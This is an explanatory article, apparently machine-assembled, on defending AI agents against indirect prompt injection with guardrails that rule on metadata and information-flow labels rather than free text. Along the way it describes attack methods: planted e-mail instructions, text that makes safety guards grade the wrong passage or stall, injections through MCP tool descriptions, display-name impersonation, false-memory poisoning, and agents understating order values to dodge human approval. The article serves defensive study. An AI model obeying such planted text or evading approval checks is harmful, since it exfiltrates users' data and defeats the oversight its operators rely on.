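# Prompt-injection resistance of agent guardrails that decide from metadata

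## Why build a guardrail that does not read free text?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Agents read e-mails, web pages and files, and in an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this content so that the agent acts for the attacker. One family of defences puts a guardrail outside the model to allow or block each proposed action before it runs. The guardrail receives only metadata about where data came from, which tool the agent wants to use and whom the action would affect, so the planted text is never an input to its decision.

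### The agent loop and the Project X e-mail

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, each with a description and named parameters. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which the model uses these tools. A conversation history begins with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model receives the whole history and returns either an answer in prose or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one function with particular arguments. If it returns a tool call, the application runs the function, adds the result to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. The loop stops when the model answers in prose.

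Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent e-mails about the progress of Project X and send the summary to a manager. The task needs two tool calls, one to fetch the e-mails and one to send the summary. But one of the fetched e-mails contains an instruction to send private mail from the user's mailbox to a stranger. If the model treats this as part of its task, it makes another sending call with the stranger's address in the recipient field. The application receives a well-formed request, under the user's own account, for a tool the user has enabled, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or break into a server.

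A related attack contains no instructions. The outsider could write that Project X has passed a milestone it actually missed, and the assistant would repeat the false claim in its summary. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists this separately as malicious data injection. A guardrail that rules on actions can do little to stop it, because the agent does exactly what the user asked.

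Attackers already send e-mails containing instructions aimed at AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

### Why the model cannot tell an order from a document

Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers have largely fixed. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them to the database as if its own developer had written them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK National Cyber Security Centre published on 8 December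 2025, David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outsider's e-mail as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. Nothing in the model's workings separates instructions from data. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions, or wrapping outside text in markers, can make an attack harder but does not create that separation.

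In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection will probably never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection. The post therefore recommends focusing on deterministic safeguards, outside the model, that constrain what the system can do. It also repeats a rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should hold only that party's privileges. If Project X followed this rule, an assistant that had just read an outsider's e-mail would have only the outsider's rights over the mailbox, which do not include forwarding its contents.

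The diagnosis has held through 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, a report from the trade conference of that name, quotes Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, as calling the problem unsolved for the same reason, that there is no reliable way to enforce privileges within a single token sequence. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes an experiment in which the vendor Tracebit set agents built on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to attack a mock corporate cloud account. Over a total of 152 runs, the agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of the runs without planted text and in 15% of the runs with it. The text worked by triggering the models' own safety refusals, so the experiment is evidence that a few planted lines can stop a current agent, but it doesn't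 show how often they could make one carry out an attacker's instructions.

### What happens to guardrails that read the same text

If text can manipulate an agent's model, the obvious remedy is a second model that checks the first, but a second model that reads an outsider's e-mail to judge it also takes in any injection the e-mail contains. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides agent guardrails into fixed rules, trained classifiers that score a text for danger, and reasoning models that read the agent's whole context and write out an analysis before they allow or block an action. The paper calls reasoning models the dominant type in recent research. They are attractive because whether sending an e-mail is harmful depends on what the user wanted, what the agent has read and who the recipient is, and a keyword list captures none of that.

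*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tested five safety guards, small models that judge whether a text breaks a policy: Shieldstral 3B, Llama Guard 3 1B, ShieldGemma 2B, Qwen3Guard 0.6B and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. For each guard, Kanwat took 113 to 536 harmful requests that it had flagged correctly and added text without changing the requests themselves. With the most effective kind of addition for each guard, 93.4% to 100% of these requests passed as safe. These figures slightly overstate the attacker's success because Kanwat chose the best attack after seeing the results. With an attack fixed before the test runs (revised for Qwen3Guard on separate training data), 71.7% to 100% still passed.

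The guards mostly did not fail by obeying injected instructions. On Shieldstral, a plain instruction to disregard the harmful part cleared none of 75 flagged requests. Kanwat's explanation, which fits Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard best, is that the added text changes which passage the guard grades, so the guard returns a correct verdict on a harmless passage the attacker wrote. Adding a warning about injections to the guard's policy made no difference. The attack also succeeded against gpt-oss-safeguard, even though it receives its policy in a separate, privileged part of the prompt, which should have helped.

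After Kanwat retrained Shieldstral on examples of the attack, the success rate on unfamiliar variants dropped from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. But an adaptive search that could query the retrained guard up to 300 times per item and see its score still got 47 of 50 items through. For 26 of those 47, ordinary harmless text chosen by the same kind of search was enough to get the item through. An outsider sending one e-mail does not normally see a guard's scores, but anyone can download an open-weight guard and practise on a copy.

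Attackers can also slow the reasoning guardrails down. In June 2026 Zhou and colleagues planted text that prolonged a guardrail's safety analysis. They tuned the text on one open model, TS-Guard-8B, then tested it on that model and seven others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning grew 13 to 63 times longer. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six earlier methods for exhausting language models increased reasoning length by a factor of 1.2 at most. A standard injection detector gave the planted text a probability below 0.001 of being an attack.

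When a guardrail is slow, someone has to decide whether to allow or block an action if its check times out, and either choice can cause problems. Zhou and colleagues ran an agent through ten shopping tasks on a test site, with a guardrail checking each step. The average check took 1.3 seconds on the clean site and 35 seconds with the planted text. They then limited each check to 30 seconds. When a timeout meant "allow", the agent filled in payment details and submitted a purchase in a run where ten checks had timed out. When a timeout meant "block", the guardrail stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent finished three of the ten tasks, compared with five on the clean site. In a test with several agents over 25 tasks, one check took more than twelve minutes.

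These deployment tests are small, at 10 to 25 tasks each, and two of the paper's claims are too broad. One is that more capable guardrail models make the problem worse because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but in the paper's web test the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down by a factor of about 7 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini by a factor of about 28. Also, planted text alone did not slow down the desktop guardrail, which was trained to answer briefly. It slowed down only when the model was forced to keep generating past its usual stopping point, which an outsider cannot do by sending an e-mail. Brief classifiers therefore seem to avoid the stalling problem, but Kanwat's additions got past guardrails of this kind.

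### The 2025 result and what came after it

The best-known evidence against defences that depend on a model's reading comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). It tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output), using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The results differed because earlier evaluations replayed a fixed set of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker looks at what the defence does, revises the attack and tries again. Against one defence that trains the model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

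Four of the twelve defenses were detectors that read text and flag suspicious passages. Attacks got past three of them in more than 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The automated attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores, which is a generous assumption, but a contest with more than 500 human participants also produced 123 successful injections against detectors under its strictest setting. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still see a modest role for detectors as a filter against unsophisticated attacks.

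Defences have improved since. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reported in November on PIPETTE, a method from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH that retrains an agent on varied attacks and teaches it to check each action against the user's request. After retraining, off-the-shelf injections succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average, and one model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected model, so the 10% figure is a stress-test result rather than an estimate of everyday risk.

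The same work casts doubt on whether withstanding thousands of attacks, a record vendors often cite, shows that an agent is secure. Two attack tools collected 7,132 and 4,282 working injections against the same small model. New attacks hijacked the version retrained on the larger set in up to 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the version retrained on the smaller set. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it.

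A fall in the attack success rate from 90% to 10% is real progress, even allowing for the difference in test conditions. But some attacks still succeed, and the attacker chooses the text and can easily send another e-mail. If the assistant has access to a mailbox or a bank account, one success may be all the attacker needs.

### Deciding from what the attacker cannot write

A guardrail can instead base its verdict only on inputs the attacker cannot control. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, a rule-based guardrail computes its verdict as *v* = *g*(*F*(*c*)), where *c* is everything available at the moment of decision (the user's request, what the agent has read, its earlier actions and the action it now proposes), *F* extracts certain features from *c*, and *g* is a fixed rule. Zhou and colleagues consider such guardrails fast and predictable but easy to get round, and they put keyword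 filters and permission systems in the same class. These two differ greatly in what an attacker can control. If *F* extracts keywords from an e-mail, the sender controls its output. But if *F* extracts only the source of the data, the name of the tool and the recipient's standing, rewriting the message does not change its output for the same proposed action, so the verdict stays the same. Planted text also cannot prolong the guardrail's analysis, because the guardrail does not read it.

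The qualification "for the same proposed action" matters. The outsider's e-mail can still change what the agent tries to do, but its wording cannot make the guardrail allow the attempt.

A few terms recur in every design of this type:

- Metadata are facts about data or an action, such as source, tool name, destination or earlier calls, as opposed to its free text.
- Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from.
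- A label condenses provenance into a mark that a rule can test. An integrity label marks whether untrusted parties could have influenced the data; a confidentiality label marks who may read it.
- The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

In the Project X case, Costa and colleagues would have the system label the planted e-mail as low integrity when it arrives from the mailbox. The label carries over to anything derived from the e-mail. While the history contains low-integrity data, the guardrail refuses consequential actions such as sending mail to an external address, so the call with the stranger's address fails. If the rule covers only external addresses, the summary still reaches the manager, who is inside the company, and it may carry whatever the outsider hoped the manager would read. The rule would also block a user who wanted the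 summary sent to an outside client, because the guardrail does not read the e-mails and so cannot make exceptions for innocent ones.

Not every metadata rule is a good one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel described attacks in which lists of approved commands made exploitation easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on the list. A rule that approves the e-mail tool by name would allow both of the assistant's sending calls. The rule has to depend on the recipient and on what the agent has read.

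The guarantee also depends on trusting more than the rule itself. Someone has to write the code that attaches labels, maintain the directory that separates colleagues from strangers, and make sure that every tool call goes through the check. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the language model itself are trustworthy. In their threat model, an attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. They note that even when no data has been tampered with, a model can misread the user and make a harmful call by mistake.

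### AgentDojo, the common test

Most measurements in this field come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments, called suites, in which an agent works with tools on realistic data. Workspace has e-mail, a calendar and a cloud drive, and is closest to the Project X errand. Slack covers team messages and web pages, Travel covers bookings, and Banking covers payments and statements. The suites contain 97 user tasks in total, and each suite also has injected goals that an attacker might pursue, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injected goal in its suite and places the attacker's text where outsiders could plausibly write, in the body of an e-mail or in a file.

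| Suite | User tasks | Injected goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The pair counts are for version 1.2.1 and come from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models against injection. The first release had 629 pairs, and older papers use that number. Eight additional goals across the 40 Workspace tasks would account for the difference of 320. These goals probably came from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark whose new Workspace goals, all involving mass data theft, were added to the original.

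Researchers summarise test results with two numbers, utility and attack success rate. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, which they report both with and without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The two do not add up to 100%, since an agent can send the summary to the manager and the private mail to the stranger in the same run. Researchers need utility as well because an agent that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Help Net Security reports a milder case from the PIPETTE tests. The detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but it discarded each flagged document along with the data the agent needed, and under one attack the agent finished only 16% of the users' tasks.

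Ordinary program code does the scoring by inspecting the state of the environment afterwards, for instance whether an e-mail was sent or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. The same argument applies to guardrails that read text. Critics have found faults in the benchmark's tasks, but its scores remain the usual basis for comparing defences.

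Its tasks also show where a guardrail that ignores text will struggle. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark built partly on the same tasks, sorts them by how much the user leaves unspecified. A question about total spending in March 2022 is fully specified, but a request to pay the bill in a named file leaves the payee and the amount to a document that somebody else may have written.

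## What does the guardrail read instead, and who can write it?

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, a guardrail that ignores free text can still see that the agent is trying to use the payment tool, which account would receive the money, and that the account number came from the file. Whoever wrote the file chose the account number but could not change the record of where it came from. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep data between requests, points out that an attacker can redirect the payment this way without planting any instruction, because the agent follows the user's plan but pays the wrong account.

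An attacker has more control over some of the guardrail's inputs than others. In the table below, "write" means that the guardrail receives text the attacker composed, and "sway" means that the attacker can influence whoever sets the input, usually the agent.

| Input | Who sets it | Can an attacker write it? | Can an attacker sway it? | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user | Yes, if the user pastes in the attacker's text | Yes, by misleading the user | A separate, untrusted field for pasted text |
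| Source identity | The mail system or other connector | Display name yes, account identifier no | Yes, by taking over a trusted account | Sender details attached by the framework |
| Integrity and confidentiality labels | Labelling code | No, unless the attacker can forge records | Yes, by using a channel with a better label | A ban on claiming more trust than one has; signatures |
| Tool name | The tool's developer | Only by controlling the tool | No, but the attacker can sway which tool the agent picks | Vetting of tools |
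| Argument types | The tool's developer | Only by controlling the tool | No | Vetting of tools; strict default for unknown types |
| Argument values | The agent | Not directly | Yes, through anything the agent reads | Comparison with the user's request |
| Destination | The agent proposes it; a directory or list classifies it | Not directly | Yes, as with other argument values | Exact matching; lists held outside the agent |
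| Tool descriptions | The operator of the tool server | Yes, by running or compromising the server | Not needed | Vetting; a client that withholds server text |
| Record of earlier calls | The platform, or the agent itself | No, if the platform keeps it | Yes, by influencing what the agent does | Logging outside the agent |
| Policy | An administrator, fixed code or a model | No | Yes, if a model writes it after reading untrusted text | Rules fixed in advance and stored outside the agent |

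### The user's request, and what the user pastes into it

Most designs trust the user's request completely. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses ordinary code to extract the permitted recipients, amounts and addresses stated in the request. These are authority arguments, meaning arguments that decide whom or what an action affects. Before the agent sends, pays or deletes anything, the code checks that every authority argument exactly matches one of the extracted values. If the user has described a recipient without naming one, the guardrail asks the user to confirm the address.

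Xu and colleagues tested this design on 15 open-weight models in 13,935 attacked AgentDojo runs where the attacker's goal needed a tool call. No attack succeeded. The defended agents completed 29.0% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents.

The result depends on the user having written the request. Suppose the user copies an outsider's e-mail into the chat and asks the agent to deal with it. The outsider's address is now part of the request, so the code adds it to the permitted values. The component that plans the agent's actions also treats the outsider's text as the user's own. Private mail could then go to the outsider without breaking CapLite's promise that nothing goes to a recipient the user did not state. Xu and colleagues treat the request as trusted, so this case falls outside their threat model.

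Other work distinguishes between trusted and untrusted text within a user's message. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise how much authority model vendors' documents give to each channel. In their summary, a user's message has medium authority, but text quoted inside it has none, like a web page. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which proposes turning untrusted text into an image before the model processes it, also treats forwarded e-mails and meeting transcripts from the user as untrusted, because nobody can generally verify where such documents came from.

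A guardrail can apply either rule only if it can detect where the quotation begins, but a chat box delivers everything as one message from one user. An interface could provide a second box for pasted text and give its contents a low integrity label. This would slow some legitimate tasks, since a user who pastes a client's signature to supply the address would have to retype or confirm the address. It also wouldn't help a user who pastes into the wrong box.

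### Sender names and other text in structured fields

In the Project X case, the guardrail distinguished colleagues from strangers. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect injections, gives the same rule as an example: internal senders are trusted and external ones are not. It warns that labelling a sender as trusted does not make the content harmless or authorise every instruction in it. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's mailbox can send e-mail that this rule labels as trusted.

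Often the attacker doesn't need to go that far, because the mail or messaging system assigns a sender's account identifier, but the sender types the display name. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes a case from a red-teaming study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which someone changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a new channel, the agent accepted the impostor as the owner and gave up full control.

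Subject lines, file names, event titles and a tool server's description of itself have the same weakness. An outsider may have written them, even though they arrive in named fields next to genuine system data. In a bank statement, for example, the bank confirms the amount and date, but the payer writes the payment reference. Xu and colleagues list transaction subjects among the places an attacker can write, and their code treats any argument called "subject" or "title" as free text.

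Even a field named "source" can be free text. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the text naming each observation's source. Industrial control systems or outside data brokers often fill in this field, so an attacker could write to it by compromising one of them or by registering a data source.

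Attackers can also choose a name that matches what the user is looking for. In one test, Xu and colleagues planted a record with the same description the user had given, so that a search might return it instead of the real one. The attack succeeded in 49 of 104 runs against undefended agents and in none against CapLite, which accepts a record's identifier only if the request states it. The system assigns the identifier, but anyone who can create a record can write its description.

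A web address contains both kinds of metadata. The network can establish which host the agent would contact, but anyone may have written the rest of the address. Maiti limits each agent to a list of approved hosts, and the list for research and development agents includes GitHub's. In another case from the Shapira study, an outsider planted instructions in a GitHub document they could edit. A host's approval is therefore weak evidence of who controls a particular page or account on it.

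Labels are safer than names because the system's own code attaches the labels. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a memory store for agents that assigns trust levels by channel. It marks the user's messages as internal and marks web pages, tool results and entries from other agents as untrusted. A program that writes to the store can claim a lower trust level than it has, but not a higher one.

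This rule works only if the store can identify who is writing. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) protects memory shared between agents by checking who wrote an entry, where it may be used and what it derives from. The design assumes that these records are genuine, and its tests do not include an attacker who forges them. Separately, a genuine label can disappear when an agent summarises a text or hands it to another agent.

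### Tools, arguments and destinations

CapLite classifies each tool by the first verb in its name and the first in its documentation. If both are reading verbs such as "get" or "search", the tool counts as read-only. If either is a verb such as "send" or "pay", the tool counts as able to change something. The guardrail blocks any tool that fits neither rule. For all 74 AgentDojo tools, this classification matched the labels a language model assigned without seeing it, and the researchers also checked it by hand.

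AgentDojo's developers had no reason to mislead anyone, but a hostile developer could give a tool that deletes files a name and a description that both begin with "get", and the code would class it as read-only. Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the tools and their documentation are trustworthy.

The code sorts arguments in a similar way. It recognises content arguments, which are free text such as the body of a message, as well as dates, times and choices from a fixed set. It treats everything else as an authority argument, so an unfamiliar type of argument gets the strict check. The same language model labelled the 79 arguments of tools that change something, and its labels matched the code's on 57. It labelled another 17 as authority arguments where the code had them as dates, times or fixed choices. These included the times of reservations and the permission level on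 a shared file. The code was stricter on the remaining five. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can still change dates and times, so an attacker who cannot redirect a payment might still postpone it.

A guardrail needs to check destinations even when the agent only reads, because a request to an attacker's server can carry private data in the address. CapLite therefore treats a web address as an authority argument in every tool. When planted text told agents to fetch an attacker's address, the attack succeeded in 85 of 168 undefended runs and in none of the runs with CapLite.

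### When the tool server writes the attack

Many agents get their tool descriptions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server can also send a general instructions field when the agent connects. Whoever runs the server writes both texts, and the agent may read them before it opens any e-mail.

*Nothing Breaks* (Han, September 2026) tested how much this position helps an attacker. Han first placed text in a document that an agent would retrieve, to try to make the agent remove a quantum-resistant option from a server's encryption settings. Han then moved the text into either a tool's description or the server's instructions field and left the document harmless. A program judged each run by inspecting the settings the agent produced. The attack succeeded through either field in 40 of 40 runs on both models tested.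 With neutral text in the same places, the agent never weakened the settings.

The outcome also depended on the client, the software that connects the model to the server. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not pass a server's instructions to the model, and the attack through that field succeeded in 0 of 40 runs with it. When Han changed the set-up to pass the field to the model, the rate returned to 40 of 40 on both models. A client cannot withhold tool descriptions in the same way, because the model needs them to choose a tool.

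Han also read the source code and documentation of other clients, but did not attack them. Goose, the OpenAI Codex CLI and LibreChat all place server instructions in the trusted part of the prompt. The MCP specification suggests that clients may do this. According to Damianakis and Psounis, tool descriptions are untrusted by default under the protocol, and they put them in the same no-authority tier as web pages. In their summary, tool descriptions that do not come through MCP have high authority.

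The retrieved document in Han's runs was clean, so a guardrail that labels only tool results would have found nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues' assumption that tool descriptions are trustworthy is therefore a strong one wherever outsiders run the tools.

Descriptions can also affect choices that look like the agent's own. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) studies an attacker who can edit one tool's description but not the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model. The attacker rewords the description to try to change the arguments the agent fills in. *MetaCascade* (2026) studies a similar attack on skills, which are packages of instructions that extend an agent. In its experiments, the attacker changed only a malicious skill's metadata, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent shortlisted the skill and then selected it. The method worked across four datasets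 and two agents.

### Who keeps the record and writes the policy

An agent that reports its own actions can leave some out, and an agent under an attacker's influence may do so. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the platform record every call. Akidau and colleagues work for the data company Redpanda and describe its product. An attacker can still influence what the agent does, and so what the record contains, but cannot make the agent erase the record.

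Akidau and colleagues apply the same principle to identity and policy. They call metadata "out-of-band" if it travels through infrastructure that the agent can neither read nor write. In their demonstration, agents manage investment portfolios for several clients. When an agent requests a client's holdings, the gateway that all tool calls pass through identifies the client from the agent's login and adds that identity to the call. If the agent named the client itself, planted text could cause it to name a different one.

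One safeguard that Akidau and colleagues describe seems weaker than they suggest. Orders above a set value need human approval, and the platform compares each order's value with that threshold after the agent has finished. They conclude that a compromised agent cannot avoid approval by misreporting the value. But the platform uses the agent's own estimate, and they describe no step that recalculates it. Without such a step, an agent could get a large order through by understating its value, even though the platform applies the rule outside the agent.

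Akidau and colleagues trust administrators to write correct policies. Progent, an earlier system, has the agent's own model write a policy from the request and update it after each call. Xu and colleagues tested Progent on the same 15 models as CapLite. Progent's policies let through 676 of 13,935 attacks, and at least one attack succeeded on 14 of the models. Without any attack, the agents completed 43.8% of tasks with Progent and 59.4% with no defence, so the policies also blocked legitimate work. Thirteen of the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and a leading commercial model might write better policies, but within the Qwen3 family the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest.

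### What envelopes and signatures can prove

The simplest protection for metadata is an envelope, a record that the agent's framework attaches to each incoming message. In Maiti's architecture for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, the envelope contains the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the routing, and the sender cannot edit it. The framework separately marks display names, quoted or forwarded messages and tool output as untrusted. An impostor who copied the owner's display name would still have a different identity in the envelope.

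In Maiti's system, however, the language model reads the envelope and must follow an instruction to rely only on it for a message's origin. Maiti calls this the most brittle of the architecture's four layers for that reason. A guardrail written in ordinary code avoids the problem because it can compare the account identifier with a list and ignore the display name. Even then, the envelope does not prove that the account's owner was using it or that the sender wrote the whole message. If a colleague forwards an outsider's e-mail, the envelope correctly names the colleague, but the text is the outsider's.

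Envelopes that pass through several programs, or that sit in the prompt as text, raise a further problem, because an attacker may try to imitate one. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses digital signatures to prevent this. The application splits the prompt into segments and gives each one metadata, including its type, its source and a rating such as "trusted" or "untrusted". It then computes a signature

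σ = Sign(*SK*, *H*(*C* ‖ *M*)),

where *C* is the segment's content, *M* is its metadata, ‖ joins the two, *H* is a hash function that reduces them to a short fingerprint, and *SK* is a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If someone changes a word of the content or raises the rating, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. A gateway checks every segment before the prompt reaches the model, and one bad signature is enough for it to reject the whole prompt.

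Peh tested forgery once, by putting a false "trusted" segment inside a restaurant review, and the gateway rejected it. Signing and checking took about 2.2 milliseconds per request. The guarantee holds as long as the key stays secret and the labelling code and gateway work correctly, so the key, the code and the gateway are all part of the trusted base.

Peh also reports that injections succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without the scheme and in none of 300 with it, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The signatures may have contributed nothing to this drop, because the protected prompts also contained explicit instructions never to obey untrusted segments, and Peh did not test those instructions with unsigned markers. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues have shown how much such tests can overstate a defence's effectiveness. Peh presents the figures as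 a proof of concept.

A valid signature proves that the key's holder approved this content with this label and that nobody has altered either since, but the label may still be wrong. Peh recommends rating "authoritative database records" as trusted, but a bank's transaction table holds such records, and they include payment references written by strangers. If the application labels the whole table as trusted, the strangers' text gets a valid signature too. Signing a label also doesn't ensure that a model follows it, so a separate guardrail still has to enforce it.

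### Provenance and truth

Even a correct, unforged label records only the channel by which data arrived. If an outsider e-mails that Project X has passed a milestone, the e-mail gets the same label whether the outsider is lying or right. A colleague's e-mail making the same claim gets a more trusted label, even if the colleague is honestly mistaken.

Karunanidhi measured how much this matters in the memory store described above, using 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer. These 360 false memories contained no instructions and made up 1.2% of the store, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The store's content screening had caught 83.2% of indirect injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360. Screening can detect an instruction by its form, but a false statement about how many playlists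 a user has looks the same as a true one.

The false memories were correctly labeled "untrusted", and the store used that label when ranking memories for retrieval. A memory's score included *w*ₛ times its similarity to the question plus *w*ₜ times its trust value, which was 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones. With the other terms equal, an untrusted memory outranked an internal one if its lead in similarity was greater than 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, it needed a lead of more than 0.175. The false memories echoed the wording of the questions and led by 0.32, so the label made almost no difference and accuracy was 31.7%.

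Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45, which increased the necessary lead to 0.544. Accuracy under attack improved to 47.5%. But the same weights cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% in a second test, which had no false memories and in which the true answers had arrived through untrusted channels. Those answers were correctly labeled "untrusted", and all of them were ranked too low to be retrieved.

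## How do labels follow data and block an action?

Karunanidhi's memory store used its labels only to rank memories, but information-flow control uses labels to block actions. It attaches them to data, carries them through every computation and checks them before an action runs. If the labels fail the check, the action does not run, however convincing the text that prompted it.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system of this kind called FIDES, which several later papers use for comparison. According to Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, designers should assume that a model's mistake or an injection can make an agent do anything a user's prompt could. FIDES therefore tracks which data the model had read when it proposed an action, rather than trying to detect whether an attacker has fooled the model.

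### Labels and how they combine

FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for "low") or secret (H, for "high"). Data may flow only from lower to higher labels in an order written ⊑, where T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. Trusted data may therefore flow into an untrusted document and public data into a secret one, but not the reverse. The two labels combine in four ways, from (T, L), which carries no restrictions, to (U, H), which carries both the integrity and the confidentiality restriction.

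When an agent combines data, the result gets the join of the labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each input. If an agent merges a secret internal report with a public web page, the calculation is

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

The merged text is both untrusted and secret, so it is more restricted than either source. A set of labels with this kind of order and join is called a lattice.

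Different people in an office may read different things, so a single "secret" label is too crude. The confidentiality label can instead list the people who may read the data. When data is combined, the join of these labels is the intersection of their lists, so only people allowed to read every input may read the result. The integrity label can likewise list everyone who may have written the data. Its join is the union, so the result's label includes every possible writer of any input.

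Suppose the Project X assistant fetches two e-mails. A colleague sent one to the user and the manager, and an outsider sent the other to the user alone. If the system trusts internal mail and takes an e-mail's readers from its sender and recipients, a summary of both e-mails gets the label

(T, {user, manager, colleague}) ⊔ (U, {user, outsider}) = (U, {user}).

Only the user may read this summary. The manager, for whom the user wanted it, may not.

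### One pass through the loop

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. In the basic version, a pass goes like this:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request enter the conversation history with the label (T, L).
2. A tool returns data, and code wrapped around the tool labels it. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own, so that an e-mail's date is trusted while its body is not.
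3. The system joins the new label into the label of the history.
4. The model reads the history and proposes a reply or a tool call. The system gives this output the joined label of everything the model received.
5. If the output is a tool call, ordinary code compares its labels with the policy for that tool. A call that passes runs, and its result gets the joined label of the call, its arguments and whatever data the tool read. A call that fails does not run. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent then received a notice and could try something else.

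Step 4 makes the method conservative. Nobody can say exactly which words in a long history led a model to write a particular address, so FIDES labels the output as if all of them did. Rewording an e-mail therefore cannot improve the output's label, but the output is labeled untrusted even when the model ignored the outsider's e-mail.

### Two policies and the Project X errand

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The consequential-action policy lets a tool with consequences run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-reader policy lets a tool send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* is the set of recipients, the rule is *R* ⊆ *S*.

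After the assistant has fetched the two e-mails, its history has the label (U, {user}). If the outsider's text then causes the model to try to send private mail to a stranger, the call fails the consequential-action policy because its label is untrusted, and it fails the permitted-reader policy because the stranger is not in {user}. But the guardrail also blocks the summary the user wanted to send to the manager, because that call fails both policies for the same reasons.

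Each policy is weaker on its own. With only the permitted-reader policy, an outsider could still make the agent delete the user's mail, but could not make it send data to people who lack permission to read it. With only the consequential-action policy, the agent could send secret data to anyone as long as its history was trusted. Costa and colleagues accept such disclosures as intentional, since no untrusted text could have prompted them.

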